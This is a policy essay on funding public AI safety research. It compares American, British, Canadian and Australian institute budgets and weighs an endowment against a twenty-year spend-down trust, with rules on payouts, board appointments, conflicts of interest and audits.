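Public AI safety research is government-funded work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, finding ways to make systems reliably do what people intend (alignment research) and developing ways to monitor systems in use. Government institutes do some of this work themselves and give grants to outside researchers. Their budgets are far smaller than the payouts of the Australian and Japanese funds, and a typical funding commitment lasts one to five years.

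### Budgets and names at the end of 2026

The main American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and has had three names in about three years. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

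For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least US$55 million on AI research and measurement, but capped spending on expanding that work through the center at US$10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's funding at US$11 million and describes a request to raise it to US$28 million for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from US$1,847 million to US$854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from removing projects that members of Congress had added to the budget. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28%.

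Congress has not settled the center's budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Britain gives its institute more money and plans its funding further ahead. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, allotted £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. If inflation is 2% a year, the 2029/30 payment would buy 16% less than the 2025/26 budget did. The department calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from programs that perform poorly. Even so, the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed Britain's first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it helps researchers plan (*Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations*,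 2025).

Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years when it launched an AI safety institute in November 2024. Australia's government committed A$29.9 million to a similar institute in its December 2025 National AI Plan.

### What politics has changed

So far, politicians have changed these institutes' purposes more than their funding. In March 2026, two of the American center's five focus areas were about security, and the other three were about spreading American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments as one of the center's jobs.

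The center still does work that most people would call safety research. It tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives someone who wants to do harm.

Britain's AI Safety Institute survived the change of government in 2024, but ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000 for research on the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

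An endowment would have protected these institutes' budgets but not necessarily their missions. Even if the American center had drawn its US$11 million from a government investment account, the administration could have renamed it and rewritten its tasks just as easily.

American science more broadly has faced a bigger threat to its funding, and the yearly vote in Congress has helped protect it. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration proposed deep cuts for fiscal 2026, Congress largely rejected them, and the administration proposed them again for 2027. Senators responded with modest increases for the National Science Foundation, while the House took a different view, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The foundation's acting head will leave at the end of the year,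 and the nomination of a new head has stalled in the Senate, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

### Proposals for longer funding

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would put the American center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would be a real gain, because an administration can now reshape the center without asking Congress.

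A discussion draft known as the GAAIA would authorize US$100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. An authorization only permits funding, and Congress would still have to vote to provide it, so the site goes too far in saying this would turn the center into a "funded mandate".

Neither measure, as these outlets describe it, would set capital aside and invest it. An AI safety endowment is therefore hypothetical, and US$100 million a year is a convenient size to test.

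### Is there a need to fund it outside the budget?

Australia's Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury accept two kinds of reason for creating a government investment fund. The government may have a large long-term liability to cover, such as pensions, or it may want to make a visible and reliable commitment to a policy over many years. A fund for AI safety research would have to rely on the second reason.

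The case for an endowment is fairly good in the United States. A researcher who chooses a public institute over an AI company has to accept a much lower salary and a budget that Congress settles months late. The institute also tests products made by wealthy companies, which can lobby the politicians who vote on its money. A company that disliked its findings could weaken the institute just by persuading a committee to leave out its next budget increase.

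But AI changes quickly, and a government may have good reasons to change course. A program designed in 2020 around the systems of that time would have needed rewriting within three years. The two Australian departments consider this loss of flexibility a drawback of the MRFF, even though medicine changes more slowly than AI.

An AI safety fund would also face the objection that money outside the budget escapes scrutiny. Tunny found A$78 billion of net spending on policy investments over four years in Australia's 2024–25 budget, and an AI safety fund would be so small by comparison that it would go almost unnoticed.

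A government can commit funding for four years within its ordinary budget, as Britain has done. Congress can also appropriate money for several years at once. Either approach would give researchers most of the security they need for a long project, so the need for stable funding doesn't by itself justify an endowment.

### Is there a need to hold investments?

Borrowing US$2.5 billion at 4% interest costs a government US$100 million a year, as much as the fund is meant to pay out. As with the MRFF, the government gains only what the investments earn beyond the interest, which is about US$32 million a year at a return of 5.3%.

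That profit has nothing to do with AI safety. If borrowing to buy shares is a good idea for a government, it can do so directly and pay for any research it likes through the budget.

A stronger reason for an endowment is that the organisation running it can own the money. The Swedish foundations could turn down a minister because they owned theirs, whereas a British institute with a four-year allocation has no money of its own to withhold. This independence requires the government to give the capital to a separate legal body. An investment account that ministers control would carry market risk without providing much independence, and would probably fail the Australian test.

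### Who should manage the money?

The choice depends on how long the fund will last, how quickly it needs cash and how much risk it can bear. For US$2.5 billion, an existing public investor looks better than a new one. Australia's Future Fund Board already runs seven funds, according to the Australian Department of Finance.

To run the small funds cheaply, the Board has four of them give the MRFF part of their capital and a fixed payment. In exchange, they receive whatever the riskier part of the MRFF's portfolio earns. The Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury say that separate portfolios would take a lot of time to build, carry more risk and have less access to some investments. An AI safety fund in Australia could join this arrangement, but sharing a portfolio would make it hard for the fund to exclude particular companies.

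### How much capital it would take

A fund that pays out 4% of its capital each year needs US$2.5 billion to provide US$100 million a year permanently. For the payout to keep up with prices, the fund must also earn 4% above inflation after costs. The Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 1* says ministers set a target of inflation plus 4% to 5% for Australia's pension fund, so 4% is the bottom of that range. The MRFF's real return, about 2.2% with inflation at 3%, is well below 4%.

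The table shows how much US$2.5 billion could pay out each year in constant prices. The spend-down columns assume equal payments at the end of each year, with nothing left after the last payment.

| Return above inflation | For ever | Over 20 years | Over 10 years | Capital needed for a permanent US$100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | US$100m | US$184m | US$308m | US$2.5bn |
| 2.2% | US$55m | US$156m | US$281m | US$4.5bn |
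| 0% | Nothing | US$125m | US$250m | No amount is enough |

The capital a permanent fund needs depends heavily on its returns. The MRFF's average return since it began rose from 4.7% in September 2024 to 5.3% at the end of 2025, which would have cut the capital needed from about US$6.1 billion to US$4.5 billion. A ten-year fund depends far less on returns, because it spends most of its money before they have much time to accumulate. To pay US$100 million a year for ten years, a government would have to set aside between US$0.8 billion and US$1 billion.

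These sums are large for the field. Even if it earned no return, US$2.5 billion would run the American center at its current size for more than two centuries. An endowment of US$275 million, paying out 4% a year, would be enough to cover the center's current US$11 million a year.

### If the important years are near

The main objection to a permanent fund is that it keeps back money that researchers need now. The argument has four premises:

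1. The most important years for AI safety will come soon, perhaps within a decade.
2. Research before or during those years is worth much more than research afterwards.
3. Researchers could use more money well now.
4. A government that fills an endowment will spend less on research in those years than it otherwise would.

If all of these are true, a permanent fund is badly timed, because at a 4% real return about two-thirds of its capital pays for grants made after the first ten years.

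Spending early can make sense even though nobody knows when the important years will come. Suppose they fall in either the next decade or the one after. A ten-year fund pays US$308 million a year in the first decade and nothing in the second, while a permanent fund pays US$100 million a year in both. On average, the ten-year fund puts more money into the important decade if the chance that it comes first is above 32%. But tripling a budget rarely triples the useful results. If it produced only 75% more, that chance would have to be above 57% for the ten-year fund to do better.

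A twenty-year fund avoids much of this guesswork because it pays US$184 million a year in both decades, more than the permanent fund pays in either. Uncertainty about timing is therefore a good reason to spread the money over twenty years instead of ten, but not to make the fund permanent, unless the most important years could easily be more than two decades away.

The value of later research depends on the kind of research. A method for aligning the first very powerful systems is of little use if it arrives after them. But every new model needs testing, and a society that gets safely through the next decade will presumably still want somebody to check what companies release. A dollar may also buy more research later, as AI tools take over more of the work.

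The field would also struggle to use US$308 million next year, which is 28 times the American center's budget. A new institution has to hire staff, set up secure computers and learn which projects are worth supporting. It could spend money faster on computing time and grants to existing university groups than on hiring. A sensible plan would probably start well below the average payout and rise over three or four years.

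The objection's weakest premise is its assumption about what the government would otherwise spend. No government in these examples is choosing between an endowment and US$2.5 billion of grants over ten years. If the realistic alternative is US$11 million or US$28 million a year, even a permanent fund would greatly increase current spending. The objection is strongest once a government has agreed to provide the capital, because it can then choose how fast to spend it.

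Defenders of a permanent fund can answer that researchers need careers and that good institutions take decades to build. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not lead a research group until the late 2030s. A ten-year fund would close just as that person became most useful, but a twenty-year fund would cover the training and several years of independent work. Parliament could also refill it, as Denmark's parliament has done, if the work still seemed worthwhile. On these figures, a twenty-year spend-down fund suits AI safety better than a permanent endowment.

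### Shares in AI companies

A fund that buys shares across the world market will own stakes in companies that build AI models or sell the chips and computing power behind them. The trust would then profit from products whose safety it studies.

If the fund held 60% of its US$2.5 billion in shares, and these companies made up 15% of those shares, it would have US$225 million invested in them. If a critical safety report took 10% off the value of one company that made up 3% of the shares, the fund would lose US$4.5 million, less than a twentieth of a year's grants. A researcher seems very unlikely to soften a result over a loss that small. But if the trust's work led to strict new rules and the whole group lost 30% of its value, the fund would lose about US$68 million, or two-thirds of a year's grants. A board worried about its capital might hesitate to fund research that could lead to such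 rules.

The trust might also learn things that investors don't know. According to NIST, the American center works with AI developers under voluntary agreements, and a similar body could discover a serious fault in a developer's model before the public did. Any trade the fund made in that developer's shares would then look suspicious, even if its investment managers knew nothing about the fault.

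If the trust sold its shares in AI companies, somebody would have to decide whether the ban also covered chipmakers, cloud providers and the power companies that supply them. Selling could also lower returns if AI companies did better than the rest of the market. Some economists would keep the shares, an approach called mission hedging, because if AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise when safety research is most urgent, and the trust will have more to spend. This would address the financial problem but make the conflict of interest worse, because the trust would have the most money when the companies it checks were doing best.

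A spend-down fund can avoid this problem more easily because it knows roughly when each grant will fall due and can buy government bonds that mature on those dates. If switching to bonds cut its return from 4% above inflation to 2.2%, a ten-year fund would pay out US$281 million a year instead of US$308 million, or 9% less. The same switch would cut a permanent fund's payout by 45%. An American trust that held only US government bonds would offer taxpayers no investment profit, but it would legally own the bonds and could demand payment when they matured, whereas an institute waiting for next year's budget can't demand its funding.

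## What rules would protect an AI safety trust from the same problems?

Suppose a government sets up a trust as a separate legal body and gives it US$2.5 billion to spend on AI safety research over twenty years. The trust could run into most of the problems the older funds have had. The table gives a rule for each problem. "Untested" means none of the Australian, Japanese, European or Canadian funds is known to have used the rule.

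| Recorded problem | Rule for the trust | Used anywhere yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Government spends much less than the fund can afford | A formula in law sets the payout | Common at universities, but not in the Australian or Japanese fund |
| New money replaces old | The trust refuses work that the ordinary budget recently paid for | Swedish foundations refused such requests in the 1990s |
| Minister chooses topics and applicants | Minister publishes broad aims, and a board makes awards after peer review | Partly, at the Australian Research Council since 2024 |
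| Grants without competition | Cap of 10% of each year's awards, with published reasons | The MRFF had a 10% target, but a binding cap is untested |
| New government replaces the whole board | Long, staggered terms and outside nominators | Outside bodies nominate most members in Denmark |
| Empty board seats | A nominee takes the seat if the minister doesn't act | Untested |
| Advisers' interests are secret | Public register, updated on fixed dates | Australian officials promised one in 2019 but had not published it by mid-2021 |
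| Awards timed for elections | The board announces awards on fixed dates | Untested |

### A formula for the payout

The MRFF's ceiling stops a government from spending too much but not from spending too little. The A$650 million planned for 2025–26 was 2.7% of the fund's opening balance, well below the 2025 average of 5.0% among 64 endowments in Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026). A 5% target would be too high for the MRFF, because those endowments belong to universities, museums and other non-profits, which often take more investment risk and receive new gifts.

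The simplest alternative is a fixed sum, which the Department of Finance and the Department of the Treasury recommended for the MRFF. They suggested ministers could also set a schedule of amounts that vary by year, which would suit a new trust that needs to start small. Australia's fund for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander land and sea already pays a set amount that rises with prices. But a fixed sum doesn't depend on the size of the fund, so ministers can set it low and hoard money for years without breaking any rule.

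Three-quarters of the 270 endowments that Cambridge Associates surveyed pay a percentage of the fund's value, usually averaged over about three years. Another 7% raise the previous year's payout by inflation or a set rate, and all of these keep the payout between a floor and a ceiling tied to the fund's value. Most of the rest mix the two methods, typically weighting last year's payout at 70% and the fund's value at 30%.

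The next table applies these rules to the MRFF's June balances, which the Department of Finance publishes. It uses only balances from before the Board's November deadline. The last two columns start from the A$650 million paid in 2022–23 and add inflation.

| A$ million | Ceiling | Paid | 4% of three-year average balance | Inflation-linked, between 3.5% and 5% of latest balance | 70/30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
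| 2023–24 | 870 | 650 | 811 | 755 | 717 |
| 2024–25 | 973 | 650 | 874 | 774 | 777 |
| 2025–26 | 1,055 | 650 (planned) | 888 | 808 | 826 |

All three formulas would have paid researchers more than the government did while staying below the Board's ceiling. The 4% rule would have added about A$620 million over the three years, and the other two between A$370 million and A$390 million. Allowing for the slightly smaller balances that higher payouts would have left lowers the 4% figures by only a few million dollars a year. If the fund stays at the A$25.4 billion that Capital Brief reported for March 2026, annual payouts under the 4% rule would reach A$1 billion in 2028–29, two years before the date Butler promised.

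The formulas differ more in a crash. If a steady fund lost a fifth of its value and didn't recover, the 4% rule would cut the payout by 7% in the first year, 13% by the second and 20% by the third. A fixed sum equal to 4% of the old balance wouldn't fall, but it would take 5% of what remained. The inflation-linked rule would reach its 5% ceiling at the same point. *Modifying Endowment Spending Rules*, which simulated several such formulas, found that payouts under a rule with a floor and a ceiling tend to stay at one or the other, and that a mixed rule avoids this. The MRFF figures show the same tendency, with the floor setting the payout in two of the three years.

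A permanent fund could reasonably use the mixed rule, but a trust meant to close after twenty years has to pay out a rising share of its balance. If it holds government bonds earning 2.2% above inflation, it can spend about 6% of its capital in the first year, 11% when ten years are left, and everything in the last year. Any money it holds back raises later payouts, so it can't hoard money past the closing date. Australia already has a fund designed to run out, the DisabilityCare Australia Fund, which pays A$4 billion a year until nothing is left. Except in its first few years of growth and its final year, the trust could also prevent sudden changes by keeping each payout between 90% and 110% of the previous one, as one endowment in the Cambridge Associates survey does.

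The payout formula has to be in the law. In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues found that universities cut payouts below their own stated rules after losses but did not raise them above the rules after gains. The effect was strongest when the endowment was close to its value when the university's president took office. A minister or chief executive may similarly dislike seeing the fund shrink during their tenure.

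In a small field, a compulsory payout would push money into weak projects in years with few good applications. The board should therefore be able to carry forward perhaps a fifth of the year's money, provided it publishes an explanation. Ministers should not have that power, because they benefit when unspent money makes the budget look better.

The formula also can't stop a government from cutting its AI safety institute's budget by the amount the trust pays out. The 2024 review of the MRFF listed a version of this as an option, in which the fund's surplus returns would pay for part of the NHMRC's grants so that the government could borrow less. The trust could refuse to pay for any work the ordinary budget had covered in the previous three years. That would protect existing programs, but it wouldn't reveal an increase that the government had quietly decided not to make.

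### Topics, awards and exceptions

Elected ministers have a good claim to choose broad aims, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. They could publish these aims every three years in an instrument that parliament can strike down. The board would then open competitions and approve awards after peer review.

The aims must not name a recipient or a project. Australia's parliament applied this rule to the Advisory Board's Strategy but not to the minister. A ban on names is easy to avoid, because a minister can describe an aim so narrowly that only one laboratory fits it. It would make this harder if the board, not the minister, decided who may apply, and if half the money went to topics that researchers propose themselves. Ministers would lose some ability to direct money to neglected problems, but they would still direct the other half.

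Some work needs a single recipient, for instance when only one group has a secure laboratory. The trust could allow this for up to 10% of the value of each year's awards, after a 30-day public notice inviting other groups to say whether they could do the work. It should count each grant in full in the year of the award, so that nobody can avoid the cap by spreading the payments. If a year's awards totalled A$650 million, the cap would be A$65 million. The two recipients named in Australia's 2026 Budget, at A$44.6 million together, would have fitted under it, but the government would have had to publish its reasons and give rivals a chance to object. Requiring published reasons is as important as the cap itself, because officials can come to treat a cap as an allowance to use up.

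The trust needs a separate way to fund emergency work. Australia awarded 75 grants in its coronavirus response in 2020 and 2021, and a serious AI incident could require work to start within days. The board could approve emergency grants without a full competition for six months, up to a fixed sum. The power would then lapse unless parliament renewed it. Because legislatures often renew emergency powers without much thought, outside reviewers should assess every emergency grant within a year, and parliament should see their findings before it votes.

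### Appointing the board

Staggered terms are a standard protection against a government that wants to replace a whole board. But if nine members serve six-year terms and three seats fall vacant every two years, a president can fill six seats, a majority, in one four-year term. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, the same president fills four. However, a member chosen in 2027 would then serve until 2036, and the field may change completely by then. That seems acceptable if the board judges priorities and fairness and leaves technical scoring to reviewers with current knowledge.

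The government that creates the trust would still appoint the entire first board. An outside panel should therefore propose two names for every seat from the start, as Danish research bodies do for most seats on their foundation. But somebody must choose the panel, and universities that nominate board members will also apply for grants. A panel that included a consumer organisation and the national audit office as well as research bodies would make it harder for any one interest to control the nominations.

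A shortlist doesn't help if the minister ignores it and leaves the seats empty, as the Australian National Audit Office found at the MRFF's Advisory Board in 2021. Under a default rule, the panel's first choice would take the seat if the minister hadn't decided within 60 days. Such a rule might be unlawful for an American federal agency, because the constitution limits who can appoint federal officers. Congress could instead endow a private non-profit, but it would then have less control over it.

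The law should also protect members once they are in office. Australia's health minister can dismiss the appointed members of the Advisory Board at will and can give the Board written directions about how it does its work. Parliament cannot strike down those directions. Members of the trust's board should be removable only for misconduct or incapacity, and any directions from ministers should be public.

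### Announcements and interests

The trust's board should announce all awards itself on two fixed dates a year, moving a date only if it falls within an election campaign. Just banning announcements during campaigns would have missed most of what happened in Australia in 2019, because the government made most of those announcements in February and March, before the campaign began. With fixed dates, winners might wait several months to hire staff, which is a substantial burden for a small team. The board could tell applicants privately as soon as it decides, though the news would sometimes leak.

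No rule can stop a party from promising money to a named institute if it wins an election, but the law could bar the trust from paying the institute unless it wins an open competition.

Board members, reviewers and staff should declare their interests in a public register every six months, and anyone who misses the deadline should lose their vote until they comply. Without a penalty, a register can fall out of date, as the Australian ones did. Some people will refuse to serve if they have to publish their finances. The register could list holdings in bands instead of exact amounts, so that fewer people would refuse and readers could still see whether a holding was large.

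### Reviewers with a stake in AI companies

Many AI safety experts work at the companies that build the models, and these companies often pay staff partly in shares. A reviewer who works for one may hesitate to support research that could embarrass it, or be too willing to support research aimed at a competitor. Declaring the interest warns the rest of the committee but doesn't remove the incentive.

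The trust should therefore bar people from scoring applications if they work for a major AI developer, left one within the past two years, or directly own shares or share options in one. It should also bar anyone who receives consulting fees, research money or free computing from a developer. Holdings in broad index funds need not count, because one company's fortunes hardly affect them. Company engineers could still submit signed comments on whether an experiment would work, so the committee could use their knowledge without giving them a vote.

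This would exclude many of the best-informed people. Suppose the trust awards 100 grants a year, one in five applications succeeds, and three people review each application. It then needs 1,500 reviews, or 150 reviewers doing ten each. If half of the qualified people have a disqualifying interest, the trust needs at least 300 qualified people who are willing to review. If applicants first submitted short outlines and staff rejected 300 of the 500, 60 eligible reviewers would be enough. The trust could also pay reviewers, recruit them abroad as Japan does, and use experts in statistics or computer security to judge methods.

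Reviewers in a small field can be biased even without a financial interest. They will often have worked with the applicants, and a group committed to one approach to alignment may sincerely think its rivals' work is a waste of time. The trust could reserve perhaps a tenth of its grants for proposals on which reviewers strongly disagree. Some of these projects would fail, but a committee that funds only what everybody likes will tend to support work the field already knows how to do.

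### Sensitive findings and access to models

Medical funders usually want results published, but an AI safety project might discover a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, and publishing the method would help people who want to build one. However, a general power to keep findings secret would also let a government hide results that embarrassed it or a favoured company.

A workable rule would require the trust to publish a short notice of every completed project, giving the kind of system tested and the severity of the problem. A security officer who answers to the board could withhold the method for six months at a time, and the trust would report how many methods it was withholding. Researchers who find faults in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing, and the trust could normally do the same. But some faults can't be fixed in 90 days,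 or at all, and an officer who is blamed only for publishing too much will keep renewing the secrecy. Someone from outside the trust with security clearance should therefore review anything withheld for more than two years.

Researchers also need access to the models, and a grant can't buy that access if the company refuses. A company that controls access can favour friendly researchers without influencing the grants. The trust could negotiate standard terms that give every grant recipient the same access, and publish the name of any company that refuses one. But if access remains voluntary, a company can withdraw from the arrangement after a damaging report. Only a law requiring companies to provide access would prevent this, and it would have to specify who protects a company's secrets and who pays if they leak.

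Computing is easier to provide, because the trust can buy it. The trust should buy it directly and share it among its grantees. If they depend on free credits from a cloud company that also builds AI models, the company has another way to influence what they study.

### How tightly to define "safety"

A government can change what a safety body does without touching its budget, as happened at the American and British institutes. The law that creates the trust therefore needs to define its purpose. The MRFF's Act is a poor model because its definitions are open-ended. In the current version, compiled by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, medical research "includes research into health" and medical innovation includes commercialisation. An equally loose definition of AI safety could cover almost any project to make a commercial product more reliable.

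A very narrow definition would also cause problems. A law that listed the main testing methods of 2026 would soon need amending, which would give opponents a chance to weaken the rest of it. It makes more sense to define the harms and leave the methods open. The trust's purpose could be research on preventing AI systems from causing large-scale loss of life, disabling essential services, helping people carry out major attacks, or escaping human control. Ministers could add other harms through a published instrument but not remove these, and at least two-thirds of the money would have to go to the original list. If the trust paid out US$100 million in a year, a government with a different idea of safety could redirect at most US$33 million.

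This wording would have allowed Britain's shift towards security, because the list includes criminal misuse and attacks on critical systems. It would not have allowed the American center to promote American AI abroad, which is one of its current jobs. A new government could change the trust's emphasis but could not turn it into a trade agency.

The trust could still pay for research that companies would have done anyway. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. The trust could require grantees to publish such methods for everyone to use, and require companies to pay half the cost of any project on their own products. Critics will also fairly object that the list leaves out harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems. Parliament should settle these priorities when it writes the law.

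A clearly defined purpose works only if the board is willing to apply it. As opponents of Sweden's 1996 bill warned, a government that controls a trust's board can set the trust's purpose aside without formally changing it. The trust therefore needs both a clear definition of its purpose and sound rules for appointing its board, since each helps protect the other.

### The democratic objection

All these rules take decisions away from people whom voters can remove. A board that is hard to dismiss could spend US$2.5 billion of public money for twenty years on work that the public doesn't value. If ministers can't control the board, the researchers it funds are the most likely to do so, because they know the subject best and care most about each decision.

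Although the law required the MRFF's Advisory Board to have a balance of experience, the Australian National Audit Office judged its 2016–2021 members very strong in medical research and health policy but weak in running health services, finance, philanthropy and consumer issues. The Board only gave advice, but on a board that awarded grants, the same imbalance could lead researchers to keep funding an approach to AI safety long after it had stopped producing results.

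The trust should therefore keep its own grantees off the board and reserve perhaps five of the nine seats for people from outside research, such as former judges, regulators and engineers from other dangerous industries. These members would depend on experts for technical advice, and confident experts might steer their decisions. But the outside members would have less reason than researchers to protect a failing program.

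Ministers should also keep a way to intervene. Australia's education minister can still stop a research council grant on security grounds but must tell parliament. The trust's law could let a minister block any award, provided the minister publishes the reasons within two weeks and parliament can reverse the decision. Researchers might avoid controversial topics for fear of a veto, even if no minister ever uses it. But a public veto is still better than letting a minister influence funding out of sight by never opening a competition.

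No ordinary law can protect the trust from a parliament determined to close it. Australia set up the Education Investment Fund in 2009 to pay for university buildings and research facilities. It was meant to last "in perpetuity", according to Universities Australia's *Education infrastructure fund closed* (2019). The next government stopped payments from the fund in 2014, according to the Australian Education Union's *Fed Govt ends education investment fund* (2019), and then tried to abolish it. Its third attempt succeeded in October 2019, and the remaining A$3.9 billion went into a fund for natural disasters, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian research infrastructure fund axed* (2019). The Labor opposition, which had created the fund when in government, voted to close it.

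The five idle years probably made the closure easier, because few people had current grants to defend and the government could point to a large unused sum. If the law had set a payout formula, ministers would have needed parliament's agreement to stop the payments in 2014.

Contracts can protect part of the money. If the trust awards US$150 million of five-year grants each year and pays them in equal instalments, it will owe its grantees up to US$450 million at any time. The law could require these debts to be paid first if parliament closes the trust. Parliament could still take back the other four-fifths or so of the original capital, and on democratic grounds it probably should be able to. A parliament that has changed its mind about AI safety is entitled to stop paying for it, but it should have to do so openly, by a vote.

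### What audits and reviews can fix

An independent audit is cheap. The Australian National Audit Office spent about A$475,000 examining the MRFF, less than 0.03 per cent of the A$1.8 billion in grants the fund had awarded by then. Its report made public the empty board seats and the unpublished registers, but only in 2021, five years after the first grants. None of its three formal recommendations dealt with either problem, and auditors can't compel a minister to act.

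Auditors should examine the trust every two years and test a sample of grants against its legal purpose as well as its procedures. This would reveal whether the board had started to fund product development or was ignoring its cap on non-competitive grants. Auditors are much less able to judge whether the board chose the right research, and if they tried, they would need the same scarce experts that the trust needs as reviewers.

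Broader questions belong in a periodic review, which the laws governing several newer Australian funds already require. For AI, five years would be a better interval than the ten proposed for the MRFF, with the first review late enough to include some finished projects. The finance officials who reviewed the MRFF also set out ways to close it and use its capital to reduce government debt. That is a proper question for a finance ministry, but the ministry has an interest in the answer. A review panel drawn from several countries, including people who had never applied to the trust, would have less at stake.

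It would be hard to show that the trust had made AI safer, even with a good review, because nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. Reviewers could check more modest results, such as whether developers and government testers had adopted the methods the trust paid for, and whether those methods had found faults that earlier tests missed.
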